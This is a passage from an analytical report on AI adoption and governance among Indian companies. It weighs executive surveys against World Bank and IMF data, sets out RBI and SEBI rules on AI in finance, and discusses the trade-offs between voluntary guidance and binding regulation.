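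| Dun & Bradstreet | Number not given, perhaps about 300 | Published August and November 2026 | Business data |
| Nasscom, in The Tribune | 574 senior executives | October–November 2025 | Represents technology companies |
| Alvarez & Marsal | Apparently about 27 technology, security and risk chiefs | Published December 2025 | Consulting, including on cyber risk |
| KPMG | 62 board members, possibly American | Published December 2025 | Auditing and consulting |
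| Salesforce | 250 analytics and IT decision-makers | June–August 2025 | Data and AI software |

Several sponsors find the most serious weakness in the area where they sell products or services. Dun & Bradstreet concludes that companies lack reliable data, and in its July release an executive calls this "the opportunity that D&B is built to address". Salesforce stresses data modernisation and directs readers to its data products. Alvarez & Marsal's cyber-risk practice finds a "governance crisis". A sponsor can produce such findings without inventing answers, by choosing the questions, setting a strict standard for a yes and putting the worst result in the headline. Alvarez & Marsal, for instance, adds companies with ad hoc audits to companies with none and reports the total, 66%, as a failing.

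Nasscom probably has the opposite incentive, because its members build and sell AI, and an industry that looks responsible has a better case against strict regulation. Its headline figures are among the most favourable, although its broad question would tend to produce high figures whoever asked it.

Samples of large companies and managers' wish to look good make governance seem more common than it is, while strict questions from firms that sell governance advice make it seem rarer. The published results don't show which effect is larger, so "about a fifth" could be too high or too low.

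In these surveys, more companies had a policy than did audits or risk assessments. The same people answered both questions, so a poor choice of companies cannot explain the difference between their answers, although wording still can. If Alvarez & Marsal had 27 respondents, about 16 had a policy and five had done a structured risk assessment, so at least 11 had a policy without an assessment. In KPMG's sample, about 33 companies had a policy and 15 did regular audits, so at least 18 had a policy but no regular audits. In ServiceNow's earlier figures for banks, policies were also far more common than the testing processes it later asked about. Managers who exaggerate would probably exaggerate about audits as well as policies, and many of these managers admitted to having no regular audits.

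## How many Indian firms use AI and how much money is spent

The World Bank surveyed formal firms in India in March and April 2026 and found that about three-quarters did not use AI at all. Unlike the executive surveys, this survey can show how common AI is across the Indian economy because it used a sample representative of all firms of a defined kind.

The World Bank's *South Asia Economic Update, October 2026* (2026) gives the share that did as 23.4%, compared with 42.7% in the United States. The Bank released the results on 6 October, alongside its India Development Update. Basu (2026), in *AI investment surges in India, but adoption stays low*, reports two further comparisons:

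| | India | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Use some form of AI | 23.4% | 42.7% |
| Pay for AI software or subscriptions | 3.5% | 23.1% |
| Score on the World Bank's AI Adoption Index | 0.27 | 0.85 |

### Which firms the World Bank asked

According to the World Bank (2026), the research firm NielsenIQ interviewed 1,355 Indian establishments by telephone in seven languages. All had taken part in a larger survey of 10,479 establishments, which the Bank selected by sorting firms into groups and drawing at random from each.

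The Bank then weighted the answers to represent all firms of the kinds it covers, and adjusted the weights for firms that took part in the larger survey but not in the AI follow-up.

The results apply to registered establishments with five or more employees in manufacturing, construction, trade, transport, hotels and restaurants, information and communication, professional services and a few smaller service industries. The survey excludes banks, insurers, hospitals and schools, although some of them use AI heavily. It also excludes unregistered businesses and those with fewer than five employees, which are far more numerous. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Indian Firms' AI Use Above Global Average, But Skill Gaps A Challenge* (2026), says nearly three-quarters of Indian factories employ fewer than five paid workers. The share of all Indian businesses that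 use AI is therefore probably below 23.4%.

If the 1,355 establishments were a simple random sample, the margin of error on the 23.4% would be about 2.3 points. Weighting makes the true margin somewhat larger. The smaller American sample, of 392 firms, has a margin of about 4.9 points. The 19-point gap between the two countries is too large for chance to explain, even if both margins were twice as large.

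The World Bank (2026) has put the questionnaire and a technical note in a public catalogue and offers the firms' individual answers to researchers, so outsiders can also check its work.

### Free chatbots and paid subscriptions

According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), which draws on the same survey, a firm counts as using AI if it has adopted any AI technology. This low threshold includes both a ten-person shop whose owner drafts messages to customers with a free chatbot and a software company that trains its own models. In Nigeria, where the Bank also ran the survey, 21% of firms that keep mainly handwritten records used AI in some form, mostly chatbots on mobile phones.

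The payment figures help a little in distinguishing these kinds of use. If every firm that pays for AI also uses it, only about 15% of the Indian firms that use AI pay for it (3.5 ÷ 23.4), compared with 54% of the American ones. The other 85% of Indian users presumably rely on free tools, AI features in software they already buy, or subscriptions that employees pay for themselves. The question covers software and subscriptions, so a firm that pays engineers to build its own AI might answer no. The share of formal Indian firms that spend anything on AI is therefore probably somewhat higher than 3.5%.

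Basu writes that the index takes into account purchases of AI software, the use of advanced applications and whether firms use AI in their core business. The scores, which the World Bank averages across firms, are not percentages. The American average is 0.85, though 42.7% of American firms use AI. The scale therefore probably goes above 1, because if it stopped at 1 and firms without AI scored zero, the average could not exceed 0.427.

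If non-users score zero, the average AI-using firm scores about 1.15 in India (0.27 ÷ 0.234) and 1.99 in the United States (0.85 ÷ 0.427). The American lead of roughly three to one would then come about equally from a larger share of firms using AI (1.8 times India's) and higher scores among those firms (1.7 times India's).

All these figures could soon be out of date. Free Press Journal's *World Bank Raises India GDP Growth Forecast To 7.1% For FY27* reports that AI use among Indian firms was close to zero in mid-2024 and has risen sharply since late that year.

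### Larger firms and AI agents

The World Development Report compares the United States with the average of six developing countries: India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand. Each country counts equally, so India makes up a sixth of the average even though its sample is the largest.

| Firms with | Use chatbots, six countries | Use chatbots, United States | Use agents or AI automation, six countries | Use agents or AI automation, United States |
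|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–19 workers | 17% | 24% | 8% | 14% |
| 20 or more workers | 27% | 51% | 14% | 42% |
| All firms surveyed | 20% | 34% | 10% | 24% |

Differences in firm size appear to explain little of the American lead. The chatbot shares in the table imply that firms with 20 or more workers make up about 30% of the total in the six countries and 37% in the United States. With the American mix of sizes, chatbot use in the six countries would rise only from 20% to about 21%, so size explains less than one point of the 14-point gap. The gap between firms of similar size is widest among the larger ones.

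The last two columns also show how unusual ServiceNow's respondents are. In its Indian sample, 54% of companies deployed AI agents. The World Bank's average for firms with 20 or more workers in the six countries is 14%, and that includes firms that use AI only to automate workflows. India's share may be higher, but it would have to be almost four times the average to match ServiceNow's.

Company size probably accounts for a lot of this, since most people wouldn't call a firm with 20 workers an enterprise. In the six countries, the World Bank also found that firms with above-median management practices were about 17 percentage points more likely to have adopted AI, after allowing for country and industry. Exporters and firms that had recently introduced new products were also more likely to use it. A survey firm looking for senior leaders willing to discuss AI strategy will tend to find companies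 like these.

### The IMF's figure of nearly 60%

In a report on India's economy that ETV Bharat covered in February 2026, the IMF said that "nearly 60 percent of Indian firms already use some form of AI". This is more than two and a half times the World Bank's share. The difference is harder to explain because AI use was rising and the IMF published its higher figure before the World Bank did its interviews.

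The passage that ETV Bharat quotes does not name the survey behind the number, so the sample and exact definition are unclear. The IMF goes on to write that employers "cite skill shortages, inadequate tools, and integration challenges", which is typical of surveys that ask managers at larger companies about obstacles to AI. It also places India well above global averages. Judging from this wording, the number may come from an international survey of executives.

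Surveys of selected companies produce similar gaps elsewhere. *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, from America's National Bureau of Economic Research, puts AI use at about 70% of firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, based on a survey of senior executives. A few months later, the World Bank found that 42.7% of firms in the United States used AI. In June 2025 the Bank's private-sector arm, the IFC, surveyed more than 2,200 companies in emerging markets that were backed by private equity or venture capital funds. The World Bank's *How AI travels* reports that roughly 40% of them had adopted AI. Investors pick companies they expect to grow, so that share is probably higher than among ordinary firms.

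The 60% and 23.4% figures could both be right if they describe different groups of firms. Suppose large companies make up 5% of formal Indian firms and 60% of them use AI. If 21.5% of the other firms use it, the share for all formal firms is 23.4%.

The definition of use could widen the gap even if both surveys asked about "some form of AI". A manager can answer yes if a single department uses AI, and large companies have more departments. If each department independently had a 10% chance of using AI, the chance of a yes would be 10% at a firm with one department and 65% at a firm with ten (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Surveys may also differ in whether they count pilots or older kinds of AI.

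The World Bank's 23.4% is a much better figure for formal Indian firms in general, because its sample, dates and coverage are public. The IMF's number may fairly describe large companies, but nobody can confirm that without knowing who answered.

### Investing in AI companies and spending on AI

Business Standard's *India among top 10 emerging markets in AI readiness* (2026) reports World Bank figures showing that private investment in AI in India rose from $1.2 billion in 2024 to $4.1 billion in 2025. The increase is about 242%, or between 224% and 261% allowing for rounding.

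The article does not define "private AI investment", but the term normally means capital that investors put into companies that make AI, for example when a venture capital fund buys shares in a start-up. ServiceNow's "enterprise AI investment" is what companies spend on AI for their own use. Because the two figures measure different spending, the World Bank's 242% does not confirm ServiceNow's 119% or show that it is too low.

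Suppose investors put 1 billion rupees into a Bengaluru start-up that sells AI software for checking invoices, and an Indian manufacturer buys the software for 5 million rupees a year. Private investment in India rises by 1 billion rupees, and Indian companies' annual spending on AI rises by 5 million. If all the start-up's customers were in the United States, investment in India would rise by the same amount, but Indian companies' spending on AI would not rise. Conversely, an Indian bank that buys an American chatbot service spends money on AI without any investor putting capital into an Indian company.

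Private investment is also very sensitive to individual deals. A single $1 billion funding round would account for more than a third of the $2.9 billion increase. Companies' spending on AI should be less volatile because it comes from many separate budgets, although a few very large users can still dominate it.

Basu contrasts the jump in investment with the low share of firms using AI, and concludes that investment "has yet to translate into comparable adoption". But a start-up that raised money in late 2025 would have had little time to win customers before the World Bank's interviews in the spring. Indian firms can also use AI made elsewhere, so adoption in India doesn't depend on Indian start-ups.

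### Estimates of the Indian AI market

Estimates of market size count what suppliers sell, so they are closer to what companies spend. According to w.media's *AI adoption in India*, Nasscom and EY expect the Indian AI market to grow by 25% to 35% a year through 2027, with software and services making up most of it. A market growing by 30% a year doubles in about two years and eight months, compared with less than 11 months at ServiceNow's rate of 119%.

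*India's Triple AI Imperative*, which BCG wrote with the business association FICCI, projects that India's AI market will be worth $17 billion in 2027. If the market were growing by 25% to 35% a year, it would have been worth about $9 billion to $11 billion in 2025. Growth of 119% in one year would have brought it to between $20 billion and $24 billion in 2026, well above BCG's projection for 2027.

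This is a rough check. Nasscom and EY may define the market differently from BCG. All three are consultancies or industry bodies with reasons to be optimistic about AI, but their forecasts could still be too low, because AI agents have improved quickly since the forecasts were made. A market estimate may also include sales to consumers and government, and it usually leaves out the salaries of a company's own AI staff, which a manager might count as AI spending.

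Still, growth of 25% to 35% is close to what ServiceNow's own figures imply. If Indian IT budgets grow by 7% in the coming year, its figures for AI's share of those budgets imply that AI spending will grow by about 37%. Both estimates suggest that total AI spending in India is growing fast but not doubling every year, which fits the view that the 119% is an average of companies' growth rates.

### Which companies the ServiceNow survey can describe

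If ThoughtLab had drawn ServiceNow's 350 respondents at random from formal Indian firms, the World Bank's figures imply that about 82 would have come from companies that use AI and about 12 from companies that pay for it. About 189 actually came from companies that deploy AI agents, a more advanced use than most of the World Bank's firms have tried, and chance could not produce a difference this large.

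Free Press Journal reports that nearly three-quarters of the Indian firms surveyed by the World Bank expect little or no productivity gain from faster AI development over the next three years. But ServiceNow's respondents plan to give AI a larger share of their IT budgets.

ServiceNow's findings therefore apply, at most, to larger Indian companies that already take AI seriously. They are uncertain even for that group, because it is not known how large the 350 companies are or how they were recruited. Some could be Indian offices of foreign companies, known as global capability centres. These centres employed 2.36 million people in India in 2025, according to Business Standard, and their head offices abroad may decide how much they spend on AI and how they govern it.

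Spending can double in a group like this while most firms pay nothing. Take 1,000 firms, of which 35 pay for AI, the same share as in the World Bank's survey. The spending figures are invented, in millions of rupees:

| Firms | Spending per firm, first year | Spending per firm, second year | Group total, first year | Group total, second year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 965 that pay nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
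| 30 small users | 0.5 | 0.5 | 15 | 15 |
| 5 large users | 17 | 37 | 85 | 185 |
| All 1,000 | | | 100 | 200 |

Total spending doubles, although no new firms start paying for AI. A survey of the five large users would show average growth of 118%, almost exactly ServiceNow's figure. A survey of all 35 paying firms would show average growth of only 17%, because 30 of them spend the same as before. A survey of all 1,000 would show that the typical firm spends nothing. All three results would be correct, but a headline presenting any one of them as the growth of AI spending by "Indian companies" would mislead most readers.

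The meaning of the 22% figure for testing, auditing and risk assessment also depends on which firms it covers. The Pioneer reported in its headline that only 22% of Indian firms have AI governance. Only 23.4% of formal firms use AI, so if the 22% applied to all formal firms, it would be good news: nearly every firm that uses AI could have these processes, and the rest would have no AI to test. The figure is worrying only as a share of companies that use AI, which is probably close to what ThoughtLab surveyed.

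It also leaves out the smaller firms that make up most of India's AI users. When a large company buys an AI system, the contract gives its lawyers and security staff a chance to ask questions. When a clerk at a 15-person trading firm pastes a customer's records into a free chatbot, there is no contract or invoice, and the owner may not know. A firm that size needs a rule about which records staff may share, though it hardly needs an audit department.

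## What Indian regulators require and what they have found

India regulates AI mainly through its existing laws and the regulators of particular industries, so whether a company outside ServiceNow's 22% is breaking a rule depends on its business. A furniture maker that has never audited its AI may be within the law. A lender that hasn't done so is at greater risk of breaking a rule, because the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, requires lenders to assess borrowers in a way that an auditor can check. The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) regulates stockbrokers and investment advisers.

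The table shows where the main rules stood in early December 2026.

| Rules or guidance | Who they cover | Status | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| India AI Governance Guidelines | Companies in all industries | Advice | Follow broad principles such as fairness and accountability |
| Digital Personal Data Protection Act and Rules | Companies that handle digital personal data | Law, with most duties due to start in May 2027 | Protect personal data; yearly audits for designated companies only |
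| RBI's digital lending rules | Banks and other lenders | Binding | Assess borrowers in an auditable way |
| RBI's model-risk guidance | Institutions that RBI regulates | Guidance, issued on 3 December 2026 | Validate, monitor and audit models |
| SEBI's reporting circulars | Stockbrokers and other market firms | Binding | Report AI systems |
| SEBI's 2025 amendment on AI | Everyone SEBI regulates | Binding | Take responsibility for what AI tools do |
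| SEBI's AI guidelines | Market firms | In preparation | Disclose AI use and keep people in charge of critical decisions |

### The national guidelines

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology unveiled the India AI Governance Guidelines on 5 November 2025, ahead of the AI summit that India hosted in February 2026 (Press Information Bureau, 2025). ServiceNow's Indian release dates them to the summit, which is three months too late. The managers in ServiceNow's survey had therefore had up to six months to read the guidelines, though that is still a short time to set up an audit process.

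The ministry appointed a drafting committee in July 2025 and asked it to draw on existing laws and review developments abroad, according to a later explainer from the Press Information Bureau. SCC Online's *MeitY launches India's AI Governance Guidance with 'Do No Harm' principle* (2025) puts "Do No Harm" at the core of the resulting framework, but the framework is advisory and the ministry cannot fine a company for ignoring that principle.

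Broad principles also let a company decide what counts as following them. Of the applicants who went on to repay, the loan model in the first section would have refused 20% of the women and 8% of the men. A lender that believes in fairness might never compare its results by sex, and so miss the difference.

### The data protection law

The Digital Personal Data Protection Act dates from 2023, but it needed detailed rules before it could take effect. The government announced them on 14 November 2025, according to its Digital India website. The rules setting up a Data Protection Board applied at once, and those for consent managers, companies through which people can give and withdraw permission to use their data, followed a year later. Most duties on ordinary companies, including giving people clear notice, securing their data and reporting breaches, start 18 months after publication, in May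 2027. Until then, older data-security rules under the Information Technology Act remain in force.

Under section 8 of the Act, a company that is likely to use personal data for a decision affecting someone will have to ensure that the data is complete, accurate and consistent. A lender could be in breach if its AI agent misread an applicant's monthly income as yearly and the lender refused the loan.

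Audits and impact assessments are compulsory only for "significant data fiduciaries", which are companies the government designates based on factors such as how much personal data they handle and how sensitive it is. Each must appoint an independent data auditor and have both an audit and an assessment done every 12 months. Whoever does them must report the significant findings to the Board. A very large bank is an obvious candidate for designation, but a mid-sized lender might not be designated.

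Even then, the audit checks compliance with data protection law. An auditor could find every consent form in order at a lender whose model refuses loans to far too many women. Designated companies must also verify that their algorithmic software is unlikely to endanger people's rights, but the rights in the Act mostly concern seeing, correcting and deleting one's data, so a company could read this duty narrowly. The law will force some companies to examine their AI's input data more closely, but it will probably force fewer to examine its outputs.

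### The Reserve Bank's rules for lenders

Lenders face more specific demands. In December 2024, RBI announced a committee to develop a Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement of AI (FREE-AI) in finance. RBI's *FREE-AI Committee Report* (2025) reviews how far existing rules already cover AI. Most RBI rules don't refer to any technology, so a duty to keep audit trails or handle complaints applies whether a person or an AI model makes the decision. Under the digital lending rules, lenders that use details such as age, income and occupation to judge creditworthiness must do so in an auditable way. The committee noted that RBI could apply this requirement to AI-driven assessments.

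If a lender pays another company to screen applications and that company uses AI, the committee regards this as outsourcing. It does not if the lender buys a scoring model and runs it itself, in which case the lender's ordinary risk controls apply. The lender is liable either way, but the committee found that outsourcing agreements did not explicitly cover AI governance or who is responsible for the AI's mistakes. A lender that outsources might therefore have to explain why an application was refused without having a contractual right to examine the model.

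The committee made 26 non-binding recommendations, including wider audits and an AI policy approved by each institution's board. RBI has since taken up several of the same ideas. RBI (2026) released draft guidance on model risk on 24 June and issued the final version on 3 December, according to EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems*. In the final version, RBI asks for a board-approved risk framework, independent validation of models and human oversight of AI.

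RBI's draft *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026) is more detailed. Almost every demand in it is worded as a "should", and RBI's binding directions prevail wherever they conflict with it. But a "should" from RBI carries more weight with a lender than one from the ministry, because RBI supervises the lender and can ask why it did something else.

Under the draft, the lender would first enter the loan model in an inventory, along with its owner, its purpose and the names of those who built and approved it. The lender should not use any model missing from the inventory. Even a spreadsheet counts as a model if the lender uses it to set interest rates.

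The lender would then give the model a risk tier based on how much it matters to customers and the business, how hard it is to understand, and how much autonomy it has. A model that can refuse a loan without a person looking at the file should rank high even if its arithmetic is simple, because under the draft, low complexity should not offset high importance. The board's risk committee would have to approve a high-tier model before launch.

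The lender should then have the model validated by someone who did not build it and does not own or use it, even if the supplier has provided a certificate. The lender should repeat the validation after launch and after any change, and send the report to the risk committee or its delegate within three months.

The draft also calls for a fairness assessment where a model might treat some groups of customers unfairly. For the loan model, that should reveal the 20% and 8% refusal rates. The draft then calls for "appropriate mitigants", such as recalibrating or redesigning the model, but it sets no maximum gap. One lender might aim for equal refusal rates, while another might accept 12% and 8%, and both could say they had followed the guidance. Another sentence tells institutions not to use "any model that harms consumer", which seems to go much further. Taken literally, this would rule out almost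 every loan model, because they all wrongly refuse somebody. RBI presumably means harm that the lender could reasonably have prevented.

For human oversight, staff should be able to override the model or switch it off, and the lender should guard against automation bias, the habit of accepting whatever a machine recommends. A loan officer who reviews 200 borderline cases a day and agrees with the model on all 200 is probably not providing much of a check. Internal audit is the last line of defence, independent of both the people who run the model and those who validated it.

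A lender that did all this could answer yes to ServiceNow's question. But RBI issued the final guidance months after the survey, so the 22% cannot reflect its effect. RBI has also proposed related rules on data governance. The draft, published in July 2026, would require lenders to name people responsible for their data, as Business Today's *RBI wants banks to appoint data owners, data stewards, data custodians* (2026) reports.

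### SEBI's rules for market firms

SEBI began by requiring stockbrokers and other market firms to report their AI systems, under circulars issued in 2019. It linked this requirement to the growing use of AI in products that investors deal with directly. Firms without any such system must declare that too, according to Chartered Secretary (2026), a journal for company secretaries, which also describes penalties for failing to report. The requirement still applies. In April, the National Stock Exchange of India's *Reporting for Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Machine Learning (ML) applications and systems* (2026) reminded its members to report for the period ending on 31 March.

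These reports should give a nearly complete count of the AI systems brokers use, which a survey of executives can't provide. But they don't show whether the systems work, since a broker could file on time every year and still be using a faulty advice tool.

In February 2025, SEBI added a stronger duty. Any firm it regulates is now solely responsible for the AI tools it uses, including data security, the tools' output and compliance with the law, according to Lexplosion's *SEBI issues guidelines on AI usage*. This applies whether the firm built or bought the tool, and however little it uses it. SEBI lets each firm decide how to test its tools. The idea is that firms will try to prevent bad recommendations if they are held responsible for them.

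This works best when the victim can recognise the harm. If a trading program buys 10,000 shares when the client asked for 100, the client will complain the same day. But if an advice tool steers cautious savers into risky funds, they may blame the market for their losses. Clients won't sue over errors they don't know about, so the firm has less incentive to look for such errors than it seems.

SEBI has been slow to issue more detailed guidelines. It proposed principles in a June 2025 consultation paper, *Guidelines for Responsible Usage of AI/ML in Indian Securities Markets*. Seventeen months later, its chairman, Tuhin Kanta Pandey, said that detailed guidelines would come soon, with mandatory disclosures and a human "in the loop" for critical decisions (IANS, *SEBI to issue AI usage guidelines for capital markets*, 2026). Business Today's *SEBI's AI rules* (2026) reports that they were still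 in preparation on 21 November. None of this affects the loan-screening lender unless it also owns a brokerage, in which case one group could have two AI tools from the same supplier under quite different rules.

### What the Reserve Bank found in 2025

RBI's supervision department also surveyed 612 of the banks, non-bank lenders and other institutions it supervises between February and May 2025, and the FREE-AI report gives the results. Together, these institutions held close to 90% of assets. Only 127 of them, or 20.8%, were using or developing AI.

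The low share is largely due to small institutions. Urban co-operative banks are often tiny, and none in the lowest size tier reported using AI, while less than 10% did in the next two tiers. Among the 171 non-bank lenders, 27% used AI in some way. Each institution counts once, so a co-operative bank with a few branches has the same weight as the State Bank of India. The share of Indian banking done by institutions that use AI is therefore much higher than 20.8%.

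RBI then asked about specific controls. The shares below are of the 127 institutions that reported AI, and the numbers of institutions are calculated from those shares.

| Control | Share of institutions with AI | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain models periodically | 37% | 47 |
| Validate for bias and fairness | 35% | 44 |
| Keep a person involved in decisions | 28% | 36 |
| Monitor for drift in data or models | 21% | 27 |
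| Keep audit logs | 18% | 23 |
| Use tools that help explain a model's output | 15% | 19 |
| Carry out regular audits | 14% | 18 |
| Monitor performance in real time | 14% | 18 |
| Have procedures for reducing bias | 10% | 13 |

So about 109 of the 127 institutions did not report regular audits of their AI. The bias checks are also weaker than the 35% figure suggests because, according to the report, institutions made them only during development and did not continue after launch. Suppose a lender tests its model on salaried borrowers, finds no problem, and a year later starts lending to street traders through an app. The model may now refuse many people who would repay. Monitoring for drift, meaning changes in the data or in how well the model fits it, could reveal this, but only about one institution in five did it.

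The report's figures on board oversight are rougher. One-third of "the respondents", mainly large public and private banks, had some kind of board-level framework for AI, and one-fourth had formal processes for dealing with AI failures. The report doesn't make clear whether the respondents are all 612 institutions, the 127 with AI, or the 76 in a second, more detailed survey by RBI's financial technology department. A third of 612 is 204, which could hardly be mainly large banks, because India has only 12 public-sector banks and around 20 private ones. A third of 127 (about 42) or of 76 (about 25) fits the description much better.

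Some of the low shares are less worrying than they look. The 127 include institutions that were still developing their first system and so had nothing to monitor in real time. Most respondents used simple rule-based or moderately complex models. If a rule refuses every applicant earning less than 15,000 rupees a month, nobody needs special software to explain a refusal. A model that doesn't learn also cannot be retrained in the usual sense.

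Simple rules can still be unfair, and not all the uses were minor. Of the 583 AI applications that institutions had in use or under development, about 80 (13.7%) were for deciding whom to lend to. The report is inconsistent about how risky these are. Its survey chapter lists credit underwriting among functions that "typically involved lower risks", but its opening chapter names credit approvals as an example of a high-stakes use, which they surely are for the applicant.

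### Why specific questions tell more

If managers took ServiceNow's combined item to require all three practices, at most 14% of these 127 institutions would have said yes, because 14% have regular audits. If they thought one practice was enough, at least 35% would have said yes, because 35% validate for bias. ServiceNow's 22% lies between the two, so RBI's results are compatible with it, but they would also be compatible with 15% or 34%.

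A specific question also leaves a manager less room for optimism. Whether an institution keeps a log of what its model did is a yes-or-no question. If it says yes, RBI can ask to see the log, whereas an Indian manager faces no penalty for exaggerating to ThoughtLab.

RBI's figures may still contain errors, because the institutions it supervises reported on themselves. An institution may prefer to hide a weakness from the body that can punish it, in which case the true shares are even lower than RBI's. The reported shares could also be too low, since the person filling in the form at a large bank may not know about every check in every department. RBI's report also contains an inconsistency. It states that 85% of respondents to the second survey, or 68, wanted a regulatory framework, but 68 out of 76 is 89%.

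The survey is also dated, having closed in May 2025, a year before ServiceNow published its first results from the 2026 index. In the second survey, 67% of the 76 institutions were exploring at least one use of generative AI, mostly through experiments such as internal chatbots. Many of those experiments have probably become working systems since then, and some institutions may have added controls. In RBI's follow-up interviews, some technology chiefs said they had included AI in their existing risk processes but had set up nothing specific to it because they were still at an early stage.

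### Why finance may not stand for other industries

RBI's results are the most detailed evidence on AI controls in India, but they cover only financial institutions. Banks have built models to predict losses for decades, and the new guidance replaces a chapter on credit risk models that RBI wrote in 2002. They already employ auditors and risk managers, and they know that a supervisor may ask to see their records. A hospital chain or a clothing retailer has less of this to build on. Only 14% of financial institutions with AI audited it regularly, so the share in less regulated industries could well be lower.

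The opposite may be true in some cases. Technology companies routinely test software and often have more AI engineers than a bank does. Indian exporters may also have to satisfy foreign customers, whose contracts can require an audit. Many financial institutions are small, and a co-operative bank may have fewer technical staff than a mid-sized car-parts supplier.

The need for controls differs too. An Indian factory that uses AI to predict machine breakdowns risks some lost production if the model is wrong, but it has no obvious reason to test for bias by sex or caste. If a survey found bias checks at 35% of lenders and 5% of factories, the gap would not show that factories govern AI worse. Comparing controls at companies that use AI for similar purposes would be more useful. For example, lenders that score applicants and employers that screen job applications can both turn away suitable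 people who never learn why.

RBI's survey covers banks, which the World Bank left out of its survey of Indian firms. But the two sets of results are hard to combine, because the World Bank counted free chatbots as AI use, while RBI asked institutions about AI systems they were using or developing. The similarity between RBI's 20.8% and the World Bank's 23.4% is probably a coincidence.

### Voluntary guidance or binding rules

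Those who favour voluntary guidance can point out that many Indian institutions use little AI. The FREE-AI committee, whose members included executives from HDFC Bank and Microsoft India, made "Innovation over Restraint" one of its seven principles and recommended more tolerance for low-risk AI. TechRadar's *India central bank head says AI can approve loans* reports that Sanjay Malhotra, the RBI's governor, described AI as "a capability to be responsibly harnessed" and argued that it can approve loans that people would have turned down. If he is right, rules that delay AI also harm people, such as a shopkeeper with no credit history who keeps borrowing from a moneylender.

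Compliance also costs small lenders more per loan decision. Suppose an independent audit of a loan model costs 2 million rupees. That is 2 rupees per decision for a bank that makes a million AI-assisted loan decisions a year, but 1,000 rupees per decision for a co-operative bank that makes 2,000. The co-operative bank may sensibly choose to do without AI, so strict rules could leave the technology to the institutions that are already ahead.

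The opposing argument is that companies don't bear all the harm their AI causes, so they will test too little if left alone. In the loan example, lowering the women's refusal rate to the men's would let 180 more good borrowers through. If, to use invented amounts, the lender earns 5,000 rupees on each, it gains 900,000 rupees in total. If finding and fixing the problem costs 1.2 million, the lender loses 300,000 by doing so. But if each of the 180 women would otherwise lose 10,000 rupees by borrowing elsewhere at a higher rate, the fix also saves them 1.8 million, which brings the total benefit to 2.7 million, more than twice the cost. Whatever the actual amounts, the lender has an incentive to ignore the women's losses.

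In *AI Roulette*, the lawyer Nakul Dewan makes a related argument that the securities market needs SEBI's proposed guidelines, which set different requirements for different uses of AI, to contain opaque and potentially catastrophic risks while keeping AI's benefits. Many financial firms also seem to want clearer rules, since a large majority in RBI's second survey asked for a regulatory framework. That doesn't necessarily mean they want binding rules, because a company may ask for a framework to get permission or to learn what a court would consider reasonable.

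RBI's survey partly supports each side. RBI's existing rules already required frequent audits and fair decisions in general terms, yet only 14% of institutions with AI audited it regularly. This suggests that general duties don't lead to AI checks on their own, and advice from a ministry seems unlikely to do better. On the other hand, most of the AI was simple and much of it was new. Some of the unaudited AI may have been chatbots that answer questions about branch opening hours, which would not have been worth the cost of an audit.

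A binding rule wouldn't guarantee useful checks either. A lender that must produce a fairness report can hire a friendly consultant, test the model on an easy set of applicants and file the result. The rule would increase the share of companies with an audit, but also the number of worthless audits.

Most participants in this dispute accept that the demands should depend on the risk. The case for compulsion looks stronger for a model that refuses loans, because the people it harms usually can't detect the harm or switch to a lender with a better-tested model. The remaining question is who decides which systems are risky. Under RBI's draft guidance, the lender assigns the risk tier itself. A lender that wants to avoid sending its loan model to the board's risk committee has a reason to call it medium-risk, so RBI would have to check the tiers as well as the tests.
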